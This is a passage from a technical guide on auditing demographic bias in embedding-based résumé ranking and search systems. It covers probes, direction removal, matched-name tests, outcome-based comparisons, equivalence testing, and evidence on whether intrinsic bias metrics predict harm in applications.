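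The result for ethnicity is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers chose the simplest classifier that performed close to the best. This suits their aim of finding a few reliable words, but it can discard many words that each reveal only a little. How well ethnicity can be inferred also depends on what people put in their résumés. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added languages and hobbies to anonymised résumés, and language models inferred ethnicity almost perfectly (F1 of about 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect), mainly from the languages. They inferred gender mostly from leisure and extracurricular activities.

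The German study used word counts, so it shows leakage from the text rather than from an embedding. Any embedding of these résumés may leak too, but it might blur the difference between two words for a specialist that mean nearly the same thing, or pick up differences in style that word counts miss. The auditor has to run a probe on her own vectors to find out how much they leak. The study also examines what models write when given a name, so it doesn't measure how men and women write for themselves. Its findings matter to the firm if applicants use a chatbot to write their résumés, or if the firm has a model summarise them before embedding.

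### Why cosine similarity may barely use the information

A probe can give large weights to the few numbers that carry gender and ignore the others, which cosine similarity can't do. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and gender affects only one number, which is 0.1 for men and −0.1 for women. A probe that uses only this number always identifies gender correctly. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, so the scores of a man and a woman with otherwise identical résumés differ by 0.2 times the advert's value for the gender number. They score the same if that value is 0, but if it is 0.1, the man scores 0.02 higher, which could keep the woman out of the top 40.

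Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, compared linear probes with cosine similarity in three chat models. They had each model play 30 invented characters and tried to identify the character from the model's internal vectors. Linear probes reached AUCs of 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80, while predictions from the most similar vectors by cosine reached 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57. When they predicted the sentiment of single sentences instead, the gap between the methods shrank to between 0.03 and 0.09. They didn't study demographic groups, and an embedding model trained to produce useful cosines could well have a smaller gap. A high probe score therefore gives the firm a reason to examine its rankings, but can't replace that examination.

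### Removing the information to see what changes

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by removing it from the vectors and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe beat the majority baseline. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

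A probe could detect where a phrase begins with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always choosing the more common answer. Removing this information left BERT's accuracy at 94%, while removing detailed word classes, such as plural noun, cut it to 12%. Across the six properties tested, a higher probe score didn't mean a property mattered more to BERT's predictions.

Deleting one direction often doesn't remove an attribute from the vectors. In Jiang's example, an attribute y is stored twice, as (y, y). If the probe uses the first number, deleting it leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover the attribute from the second. In his experiments with small sequence models, new probes regained the original accuracy in every case he checked. The model's behaviour after such a deletion, changed or not, therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the attribute.

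Deleting many directions causes the opposite problem, because it can damage the other information in the vector. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the word-class experiment and had to delete 765 directions, almost as many as there are numbers in each BERT vector. BERT's accuracy fell to 15%, but deleting 765 random directions lowered it to 5%, so the drop wasn't evidence that word classes mattered. They then deleted only the directions between each class's average vector and the average of the rest. This took 45 directions and lowered the accuracy to 65%, while deleting 45 random ones left it at 94%.

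With only two groups, this method deletes a single direction, the difference between the group averages. In Jiang's example, if y is 1 for women and −1 for men, the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Deleting the direction between them turns every vector into (0, 0), so a new probe can't tell the groups apart.

The firm could apply this test to its ranking. The auditor takes the résumé vectors of past applicants for engineering jobs, subtracts the women's average from the men's, and scales the difference to length 1 to get a vector u. She replaces each résumé vector v with v − (v · u)u. She then trains new linear and non-linear probes to check how much gender information remains in the vectors of people she didn't use to calculate u. Next, she ranks the résumés again and counts how many enter or leave the top 40. She repeats the count after removing random directions instead of u. If removing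 u changes the list much more, the ranking depends on something that differs between the men and women. This could be gender itself or a relevant specialism that more of the men have, so she should read the résumés that moved.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a similar test in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using language models that decide whom to interview. When the prompts included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. They found the directions for race and gender in a separate set of texts, then moved every candidate's vector to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This typically reduced the gaps to below 1%. It also shrank the gaps when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. This is good evidence that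 the models inferred race from the college and used it, although colleges also differ in prestige.

Information that a system doesn't use today can affect its decisions later. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov found that when they trained an occupation classifier on unbalanced data, its advantage for women over men was generally larger in professions with a larger share of women (a correlation of 0.76). Training on equal numbers of men and women in each profession reduced the correlation to 0.32, but gender remained almost as easy to extract. When they then retrained only the last layer on the unbalanced data, the correlation rose to 0.70. The same could happen to the firm if it stored its résumé vectors and later trained a classifier on them to imitate its past hiring decisions.

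## Testing the application with matched inputs and real outcomes

A probe shows what someone could learn from the résumé vectors, but the firm's harm statements concern who reaches the top 40. To check them, the auditor has to run the finished system and compare its results for different groups. In a matched-input test, she gives the system the same résumé with different names and sees whether the result changes. In a test on labelled outcomes, she runs the system on real applicants already judged qualified or unqualified and compares how often it picks the qualified members of each group.

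### How to run a matched-input test

The method comes from field experiments like Bertrand and Mullainathan's, in which employers received résumés that differed only in the name. For the firm's first harm statement, about African American and European American names, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a sample of past adverts, with the 400 or so résumés that each one attracted.
2. Choose at least 20 names per group by the same rules as for an association test, and keep some back for a final check.
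3. Pick one résumé, give it a white name and run the system. Then give it a Black name and run the system again, leaving the other 399 résumés as they were. Each run should include everything the firm uses in practice, such as the software that extracts text from PDFs, any limit on length and any later ranking step.
4. Record the cosine, the rank, and whether the résumé reached the top 40 in each run.
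5. Repeat this for many résumés, names and adverts, and analyse the differences within pairs.

The last step matters because applicants differ from one another far more than two versions of the same résumé do. Suppose 200 résumés score 0.004 higher on average with a white name than with a Black name, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.010. The standard error is 0.010/√200 = 0.0007, so the gap is nearly six standard errors from zero. If the auditor had instead compared 200 applicants with white names to 200 others with Black names, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error would have been 0.05 × √(2/200) = 0.005. She could not have distinguished a gap of 0.004 from chance.

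Selections need a different test. Suppose 1,000 pairs give these results:

| | Black name reaches top 40 | Black name misses it |
|---|---|---|
| White name reaches top 40 | 70 | 24 |
| White name misses it | 10 | 896 |

The selection rate is 9.4% with white names and 8.0% with Black names. The difference comes from the 34 pairs in which the name changed the result, 24 in favor of the white name and 10 in favor of the Black name. Under McNemar's test, 34 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 2.4% of the time (p = 0.024).

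The auditor should report all three measures, since a change in cosine or rank may have no consequences. An applicant whose résumé falls from 200th to 240th place loses nothing, because recruiters wouldn't have read it at either rank.

### Controls

A ranking can also change because the system is unstable. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial embedding models with 1,700 résumés and 154 job adverts. They measured "exclusion", the share of résumés in the top n that drop out after a change of name. When the new name suggested a different race or gender, an average of 46% of the top five dropped out. Even in the top 100, more than 12% dropped out with every model.

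These figures alone don't establish severe discrimination, because exclusion counts changes that hurt white applicants as well as those that hurt Black applicants. Also, if the fifth and sixth résumés have nearly the same cosine, almost any edit can swap them. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also replaced names with others from the same group, swapped ten random characters with neighbouring keys to imitate typos, and replaced line breaks with spaces. Some of these changes excluded about as many résumés as changing the applicant's race or gender did.

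An applicant who loses an interview because of a line break can reasonably complain, but not of racial bias. To find a racial disadvantage, the auditor has to check whether the version with the Black name loses the interview more often than the version with the white name. She should also swap names within each group to measure how much any new name changes the results.

A résumé without a name is useful as a third version, but it is a poor baseline on its own. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared how language models rate résumés with and without names. One Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. An auditor who had compared only Black names with the nameless version would have reported a racial penalty, even though white names also lowered the rating.

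### Comparing outcomes for real people

A matched-input test measures only the effect of the signal that the auditor changes. If women describe their work differently from men, putting a woman's name on a man's résumé doesn't reproduce that difference. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) point out that swapping the gendered words in a biography shows what a classifier would predict for the same text with those words changed, but not what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender. Much else in the text might then have been different.

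"Bias in Bios" (De-Arteaga et al., 2019) became a model for testing real outcomes. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the first sentence of each, which named the occupation, and trained three classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. One classifier used averaged fastText word vectors, another used a list of the words in the text, and the third was a neural network.

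For each occupation, they calculated the true positive rate, which is the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly, and subtracted the men's rate from the women's. With the word lists, the classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so their share of the correctly recognised surgeons was

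(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

If a recruiter used this classifier to find surgeons, women's share of the pool would fall from 14.6% to 11.6%. If a second system with the same error rates then searched that pool, their share would fall to about 9%.

The fewer women there were in an occupation, the worse the classifier was at recognising them compared with men (a correlation of 0.86 for the word vectors). Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" reduced the gaps without much loss of overall accuracy, but the correlation was still 0.71. A matched-input test on the edited biographies would not detect the remaining gaps, because there are no names or pronouns left to swap.

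The two kinds of test could also lead to different conclusions about the same system when names and pronouns were included. When the researchers deleted first names and swapped the other gendered words, 12.2% of predictions changed for the classifier using word vectors, 5.5% for the one using word lists and 4.6% for the neural network. Yet all three classifiers had similar correlations between their gaps and the share of women in each occupation.

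These gaps don't have a single cause. Male and female surgeons may have different specialisms or emphasise different things in their biographies, and the researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart. The gaps still show that the classifier serves one group worse, and the firm's second harm statement covers the same kind of harm to applicants who write in dialect.

### Finding labels the firm can trust

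De-Arteaga and colleagues had reasonably reliable labels because biographies state people's occupations, but no document states whether an applicant is qualified. If the firm used its past interview decisions as labels, a ranking that repeated its recruiters' prejudices would get a perfect score. Job performance is no better as a label, because the firm knows it only for the people it hired.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, avoided this problem by using 24,000 synthetic profiles, each with two suitability scores, one fair and one biased by gender. They trained models on the biased scores, as a firm with prejudiced records would, and then counted how many of the 100 applicants with the highest fair scores appeared in each model's top 100. They repeated this with nine embedding models.

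| Biographies | Qualified men found | Qualified women found |
|---|---|---|
| With names and pronouns | 90% to 98% | 35% to 47% |
| With explicit gender clues removed | 78% to 86% | 61% to 71% |

All nine systems missed more than half of the qualified women when the biographies contained names and pronouns. This mostly shows the effect that biased training scores can have, and shouldn't be blamed on the embeddings alone. The table also isn't a reliable ranking of the nine models. The percentages imply that the 100 best applicants were 49 men and 51 women, so each woman found or missed changes the women's figure by two points.

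The firm has no fair scores, but it could have recruiters judge a random sample of past applicants without seeing their names or ranks. At least two recruiters should read each résumé so the auditor can check how often they agree. Recruiters may still be prejudiced against a writing style, so they should judge applicants by the job's actual requirements.

Suppose they find 50 qualified men and 30 qualified women among the 400 applicants for one job, and 24 of the men and 9 of the women reached the top 40. The true positive rates are 48% for men and 30% for women, a gap of 18 points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 39-point disadvantage for women to a 3-point advantage, so the firm needs data from more adverts. The firm should also compare false positive rates, the shares of unqualified men and women who reach the top 40, because each one takes a place that a qualified person could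 have had.

### White and Black names in résumé ranking

In the best-known matched-input study of embeddings, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ranked résumés much as the firm does. They collected 554 résumés and 571 job adverts in nine occupations, and used three text embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B. They made versions of each résumé with different names at the top, using 20 first names for each combination of race and gender and always the surname Williams. They ranked the versions by cosine similarity with each advert and selected the top 10%. They then used a chi-square test to check whether each group's share of the selected résumés differed from an equal split by more than chance would explain.

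Testing three models on nine occupations gave 27 tests for race. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of them and Black names in 8.6%. In the tests for gender, men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's names in 11.1%. White men's names had the advantage over Black men's names in all 27 tests.

(The 85.1% corresponds to 23 tests, but 8.6% of 27 isn't a whole number. Two tests would be 7.4% and three would be 11.1%.)

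The result changed with the choice of names. In the main tests, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, because the United States has about 5.5 times as many white people as Black people. When the researchers repeated the race tests with white names about as common as the Black men's names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%.

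This reversal shows that names affect the three models' rankings, but the direction of the effect depends on which names the auditor picks. The models therefore do not simply favour white names. The comparison between Black and white men also used the more common white names, so name frequency may have contributed to that result too.

The first set of names could still be the better guide to what happens to applicants. If Black applicants usually have rarer names and the system ranks rare names lower, they lose interviews even if the system responds only to frequency. The second set comes closer to testing whether race matters apart from frequency. But population size doesn't determine how common each name is, because a group 5.5 times as large could have 5.5 times as many different names, each no more common than the other group's.

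The frequency of a name is also hard to measure when the word has other meanings. "May" occurs 281 million times in the collection and "John" 222 million times, but "May Williams" occurs about 4,500 times and "John Williams" about 643,000 times. Most occurrences of "May" must be the month or the verb. "Hope" and "Grant" on the white lists and "Kenya" on the Black list have the same problem.

Frequency can't explain all the results either. According to the published counts, the Black women's names were rarer than the Black men's, with a median of about 0.5 million occurrences against 1.8 million. Yet the women's names had the advantage in 66.7% of the tests between these two groups, and the men's in 14.8%. The names also differ in other ways. The second set of white names includes Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest older applicants, and the Black men's names include Mohammad and Ahmad,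 which suggest Muslim applicants.

The share of significant tests is a poor measure of how large the disadvantage is. There were 20 teachers' résumés, each with 80 names, and 52 adverts, so the top 10% contained 160 versions per advert, or 8,320 in total. A single test that treats all of these as independent gives p < 0.001 for a split of 52% to 48%, but they aren't independent because they are versions of only 20 résumés.

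Seshadri and colleagues found the same weakness when they applied this measure to their own models. When they tested each advert separately, 3.66% of the tests showed significantly uneven selection. When they combined the adverts for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.68%. They attribute the rise more to the sensitivity of the measure than to a change in the selections. The favoured group also varied between models, with white women most often having the largest share in Cohere's and white men in Mistral's.

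When Wilson and Caliskan shortened résumés to just a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and the gaps between selection rates grew. A name makes up more of a short text, so it has more influence on the vector. If the firm embeds short candidate profiles as well as full résumés, the auditor should test the two kinds of text separately.

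### Searching police reports

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) reports a matched-input test of six embedding models that a police force might use to search its records. A language model wrote 50 short incident texts and 20 queries such as "Who assaulted someone?". Each text had five versions. Four described the person involved as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth gave no race.

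Dutta measured two things for each model. The cosine gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of the five versions' average cosines. The rank shift is the number of places between the version without a race and a version with one, ignoring the direction. These are the averages for violent and property crimes:

| Model | Cosine gap | Rank shift (places) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 |
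| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.0064 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base | 0.0180 | 3.49 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.0193 | 6.24 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6 | 0.0194 | 7.18 |

The model with the smallest cosine gap, ada-002, has the largest rank shift, probably partly because its cosines are close together. If neighbouring texts in a ranking differ by 0.0005, a gap of 0.0043 moves a text past eight others. If they differ by 0.005, a gap of 0.018 moves it past only three. Raw cosine gaps therefore can't show which of two models is more biased.

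The two measures also treat opposite changes differently. If the word "Black" moves a report up eight places for one query and down eight for another, the changes can cancel out in the average cosine, but the average rank shift is still eight because it ignores direction. A model could therefore have a large rank shift because it is unstable, without putting any group at a consistent disadvantage.

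The design inflates the rank shifts as well. Each query for a violent or property crime ranked 100 texts, five versions each of 20 incidents, so every text was ranked against four near-copies of itself. If race had no systematic effect and the five versions of each incident always took neighbouring places in random order, two of them would be two places apart on average, more than the 1.82 measured for text-embedding-3-small. A real archive would contain only one version of each report. Dutta could have avoided the inflation by adding one version at a time to a fixed archive, as in the procedure for the firm.

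Compared with no description of race, the words "Black", "Asian" and "Hispanic" lowered the cosine in most tests, while "White" made no significant difference. Cohen's d never exceeded 0.068, and 0.2 is usually considered small. However, the published d appears to be the mean difference divided by the variation between different incidents and models, which has little effect on which of two versions of the same report ranks higher. Dividing by the variation within pairs gives a larger d. For "Hispanic" in violent incidents, the published t-value of 11.36 and 960 pairs imply 11.36/√960 = 0.37, instead of the published 0.032.

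Neither number measures how many relevant reports a police force's officers would miss. The texts were two to four sentences long, so one word about race had more influence than it would in a full report. The 960 pairs also came from only 20 incidents, eight queries and six models, so the significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. It also isn't obvious who is harmed when a search misses reports about Black suspects. This may harm the victims, but it may also draw more police attention to white suspects.

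Dutta advises agencies to choose their model by these results, and says that moving from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to text-embedding-3-small reduces bias by 67%. That percentage has no clear meaning because it compares raw cosine gaps across two models. But text-embedding-3-small also does better on rank shifts, which gives the advice some support for searches like these. In the résumé study by Seshadri and colleagues, however, the same model was one of the two with the highest exclusion after name changes, and Cohere's model had the lowest. An organisation changing its model should therefore compare candidate models on its own documents.

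### Job titles and currencies

Some signals of a person's social group are built into a language. Most German job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" for an author. *Mind the Gap* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2025) examines how these forms affect software that assigns survey answers to one of 1,286 official occupation codes. The software embeds the job title and suggests the five codes whose descriptions are most similar to it.

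The researchers tested five models on 39 pairs of masculine and feminine job titles from a German survey, using seven versions of the code descriptions. The two forms received at least one different suggestion in 54% to 82% of the pairs, depending on the model and descriptions. In one case, the suggestions included composer for "Autor" (male author), but editor and notary for "Autorin" (female author).

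These differences matter only if they affect the final code. The researchers also used codes assigned by professional coders to check how often the five suggestions included the right one. With OpenAI's model and one version of the descriptions, they did for 72% of the feminine titles and 54% of the masculine ones. With IBM's model, the suggestions included the right code 15 percentage points more often for masculine titles with one version of the descriptions, and results were otherwise broadly balanced.

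The 18-point gap for OpenAI's model is a difference of seven titles, 28 against 21. If the feminine form alone succeeded in ten pairs and the masculine form alone in three, McNemar's test would give p = 0.09. The gap was also the largest among 35 combinations of model and descriptions, so chance could well have produced it. Feminine titles did better in five of the seven versions for this model, but these tests weren't independent because they used the same titles. The study shows clearly that the two forms get different suggestions, but it is too small to show that either gender gets worse ones.

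A currency can signal nationality or wealth. Sudevan, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models*. They found that replacing one currency with another could change a text's predicted sentiment and reverse a prediction about whether a borrower would default. The models also failed to align a currency's name, symbol and abbreviation.

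However, changing only the currency can change the size of the debt. A debt of 50,000 dollars is much larger than one of 50,000 rupees, so a credit model should treat them differently. To isolate the currency's associations, an auditor has to convert the amount too. Replacing "euro" with "EUR" is a good control because it leaves the debt unchanged. If this replacement also reverses predictions, at least part of the problem is instability.

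### How many pairs to test

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it at p < 0.05, she needs about

n = 7.84 × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (smallest gap)²

Detecting a cosine gap of 0.002 requires 196 pairs when the differences have a standard deviation of 0.010. Detecting a difference in selection rates requires many more, because changing the name usually doesn't change the result. If the results differ in 3% of pairs, detecting a net difference of one percentage point requires about 7.84 × 0.03/0.01² = 2,350 pairs.

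These figures assume that the pairs are independent. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen résumés, used 24,024 pairs of Black and white candidates, four for each of 6,006 job adverts. Pairs for the same advert tend to give similar results, so four of them provide less information than four pairs from different adverts. The auditor can allow for this by resampling whole adverts when she calculates the confidence interval. She should also resample names, because with only five names per group, the results from thousands of pairs would mostly reflect those particular names.

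Running the same résumé through the system again gives no new information if the result is always the same. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, show that this lack of randomness can invalidate a standard audit, which fits a regression to an algorithm's prices and treats the residuals as random noise. Pricing algorithms usually have no randomness, so the residuals only reflect the regression's failure to reproduce the algorithm's formula.

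Huang and Hooker applied corrected formulas for standard errors to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual standard errors were wrong by a factor of up to 2.6 in either direction. One test compares two regressions on the same prices to see whether a variable acts as a proxy for race. The standard version treats the regressions as independent, which is similar to ignoring the pairing of résumés in an audit, and it flagged none of the insurers. The corrected version found a statistically significant proxy effect for all 34, and for 16 the effect also exceeded the researchers' size threshold. Because the data covered postcode areas and race was estimated indirectly, they present the results as an illustration and not as a verdict on any insurer.

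Comparing six pairs of groups on 20 adverts makes 120 tests, so the results need the same corrections for multiple comparisons as a search for unknown associations. The auditor should name one main comparison for each harm statement in advance and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the rest, as Seshadri and colleagues did with their tests. Any retest after the firm changes the system should use the names she kept back.

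### Showing that a gap is small enough

A small test can miss a real difference between groups, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the system treats them equally. A very large test can make even a trivial gap significant. Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two versions of a medicine have nearly the same effect. The auditor sets the largest gap she would accept, then tests whether the real gap is within that limit.

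The usual method, TOST, consists of two one-sided tests. The first checks whether the data rule out a gap above the upper limit, and the second checks whether they rule out one below the lower limit. At the 5% level, the system passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between the two limits.

In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, white names had an advantage of 1.4 points, with a standard error of 0.58 points. The 90% interval is 1.4 ± 1.645 × 0.58, or 0.4 to 2.4 points. If the tolerance is 2 points either way, the interval extends past the limit, so the auditor can't pass the system, but she can't say that the gap exceeds 2 points either. Huang and Hooker call this verdict "insufficient information", rather than "pass" or "fail".

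With 4,000 pairs and the same rates, the interval would narrow to 0.9–1.9 points. The system would pass, even though the gap would clearly differ from zero. If the whole interval were above 2 points, the system would fail.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance, so the firm should set it before the test, based on the harm and any legal threshold for selection rates. It should also decide whether a false accusation or a missed violation would be worse. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose a separate test for each concern. One certifies a violation and keeps false accusations rare, while the other gives an early warning and is designed to miss as few violations as possible. The firm could use an early-warning test for routine checks and require stronger evidence before it reports a breach.

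### Rerankers and recruiters

In many search systems, the embedding only makes a first selection. A reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each document, then reorders the selected documents. Dutta didn't test a reranker and notes that later steps could reduce or increase the bias. If the firm added a reranker that read the top 100 résumés, it might move a candidate from 70th place to 10th, but it couldn't move up a candidate whom the embedding had ranked 130th. The auditor should record the results before and after reranking to tell which step causes a gap.

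A language model used as a reranker can appear biased when it is not. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested nine language models on 620 matched résumés, warns that a model's apparent preference for a group may come from the order in which it reads the candidates or from the answers it is allowed to give. If the résumé with the white name always comes first and the model tends to choose the first one, the audit will find a preference for white names. The auditor should run every comparison in both orders and allow a tie. The paper also found that the models looked equally good at inferring ethnicity from prominent clues and differed meaningfully only when the clues were faint, so a test with only the most distinctive names could miss differences between rerankers.

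Some firms also have a language model summarise the selected résumés. Seshadri and colleagues compared summaries of matched résumés on measures such as reading ease and how positive the wording was. The summaries differed significantly in up to 20% of tests when the name or activities suggested a different race, and in up to 3% when they suggested a different gender. A firm could therefore shortlist two groups equally and still describe them differently to its recruiters.

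The recruiters' own choices can't be predicted from the ranking either. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people advised by an AI that favoured one race picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without the AI chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. A recruiter who makes the final decision may therefore do little to correct a biased list.

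To test this, the firm could give recruiters realistic lists of candidates and ask whom they would interview. It would randomly assign names and ranks to the candidates, so that the auditor can separate the effect of one from the other. No recruiter should see two versions of the same résumé, because they would guess the purpose of the test. Some recruiters should get the résumés unranked and in random order, to show what they would have chosen without the system.

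## How well tests on the vectors predict harm in use

The firm's engineering shortlists may be fair or may unfairly leave out women, whether or not a WEAT finds that its embedding links men with engineering. Unsupervised Bias Enumeration suggested treating a finding of bias as a red flag and a finding of none as a green light, which assumes that tests on the vectors provide some information about the finished system.

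A bias score computed from the vectors could predict which systems treat groups unequally, or it could measure a cause of the unequal treatment, so that lowering the score makes the system fairer. A score can predict without measuring a cause. If an embedding and a firm's hiring records reflect the same prejudice, their biases will correlate, but correcting the embedding will not change the records.

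### Pushing bias up and down

When Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, they knew of no study that had checked whether reducing bias in an embedding reduces it in an application. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, and raised and lowered their bias by two methods. The first altered the training text. To lower the bias, they deleted some sentences that fitted a stereotype, such as one about a woman who was a talented housekeeper, and to raise it, they deleted some that contradicted a stereotype. They never removed more than 5% of the text. The second method, an algorithm called Attract-Repel, altered the finished vectors by pulling chosen pairs of words together and pushing others apart. To lower the bias, for example, it moved "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst".

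After each change, the researchers ran a WEAT, trained an application on the altered vectors, and measured the application's bias. They trained hundreds of models this way. One application was pronoun resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. They compared its performance on sentences that fit a stereotype about jobs with its performance on sentences that contradict one, such as a sentence about a female farmer. The other application detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and they compared its performance on tweets aimed at different groups. They measured gaps in precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and in recall, also called the true positive rate.

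If WEAT predicted bias in applications, every combination should have shown a clear positive correlation.

| Application and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English pronouns, gender | Moderate positive correlation | None |
| English hate speech, gender | Recall only: positive after altering the vectors, negative after altering the text | The same, but stronger |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Negative for precision |
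| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision | Positive for recall, only after altering the text |

The Spanish results come from fewer models, and some of these correlations are probably noise. The English hate speech results are harder to dismiss as noise, because the sign of the correlation depended on how the researchers had changed the bias. Even with unaltered embeddings, the gender gap changed direction, as the detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

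Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think fastText behaved less predictably because it builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word, so changing one word also affects others that share those fragments. Modern text embedding models also split words into pieces, and the researchers expected the relationship between test results and harm in use to be even less clear for these models. They advise engineers either to find the exact combination of word lists, embedding and task for which a WEAT is predictive, or to test the application directly. Direct testing may take no more work.

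### Matching the words

Katô and Miyao (2024) objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the two kinds of test had mostly measured different biases. One of the WEATs measures whether maths words are closer to male words than arts words are, while the pronoun test covers jobs such as physician and secretary. An embedding could easily have one of these biases without the other.

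They repeated the English experiments with words taken from the application tests. For the pronoun test, they used the stereotyped jobs in the test sentences and "he", "him", "she" and "her". For the hate speech test, they picked words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about or by each group. They made 45 versions of each embedding with different amounts of bias and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the versions.

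| Application | WEAT with its standard words | WEAT with the application's words |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, tweets aimed at men or women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, tweets in white or African-American English | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The objection held for pronoun resolution, but matching the words hardly helped with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, and the detector classifies the whole tweet. A pronoun resolver, by contrast, has to link a job with a pronoun, which is close to what the WEAT measures.

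The correlations for pronouns probably overstate how well a WEAT would work for a firm choosing between models. The researchers altered the embeddings with an expanded version of the test's word lists, so the bias in job words varied far more than it is likely to among models on the market. When scores vary less, other differences between models matter more and the correlation falls.

An embedding that scores zero may still be harmful, even when the correlation is high. At a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun resolver's F1 (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences. The correlation shows that embeddings with higher scores tend to produce larger gaps, but it doesn't show the score at which the gap disappears. The resolver had also learned from its own training texts, which may have contained the same stereotypes about jobs.

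To predict harm in an application, a test on the vectors has to match the application's texts as well as its words. When Orgad and Belinkov ran their probe on sentences from the pronoun test instead of the biographies, the correlation between its results and unequal occupation predictions almost disappeared (r² = 0.025), although the models and their predictions were the same.

Whether a test on the vectors predicts harm also depends on the choice of application test. In the same study, the gap between women's and men's precision grew with the share of women in an occupation (correlation 0.71). When the researchers balanced the test data to contain as many men as women in each occupation, the correlation became −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the balancing method. Balancing can reverse the gap even when the classifier's recognition rates and number of errors stay the same. Suppose a classifier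 recognises 81 of 90 female nurses and 8 of 10 male nurses, and wrongly labels 10 other women and 5 other men as nurses. Its precision is 81/91 = 0.89 for women and 8/13 = 0.62 for men. With 50 nurses of each sex, its precision is 45/55 = 0.82 for women and 40/45 = 0.89 for men. No test on the vectors could predict both results, so the firm has to decide which gap matters before asking whether a score predicts it.

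Unstable scores also limit how well a test can predict harm. If a test's results correlate at only 0.25 with those of an equivalent version, and the application test has a reliability of 0.81, the correlation between the two tests should not exceed √(0.25 × 0.81) = 0.45, even if the underlying biases are perfectly correlated. Sentence templates have this problem. Delobelle and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between the scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", although the two templates contain the same words. They also compared several bias scores with gaps in occupation prediction across five language models, with mixed results. With five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at p < 0.05, so most of these comparisons are weak evidence either way.

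### When training continues after the embedding

Many applications fine-tune a language model, which means training it further for their task. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested whether bias in the original model survives fine-tuning. The study fine-tuned the model RoBERTa for two tasks, predicting occupations from biographies without pronouns and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how strongly the model linked each occupation with "she" or "he", and how negative its completions were for sentences about groups such as gay people or Muslims. These scores come from the model's word predictions rather than from cosines.

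They then added random noise to the model's word vectors, removed gender directions from them to varying degrees, or skipped the original training. These changes greatly altered the bias before fine-tuning but mostly didn't affect the bias afterwards. However much gender information they removed, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping the original training reduced the typical bias a little, but not the largest biases.

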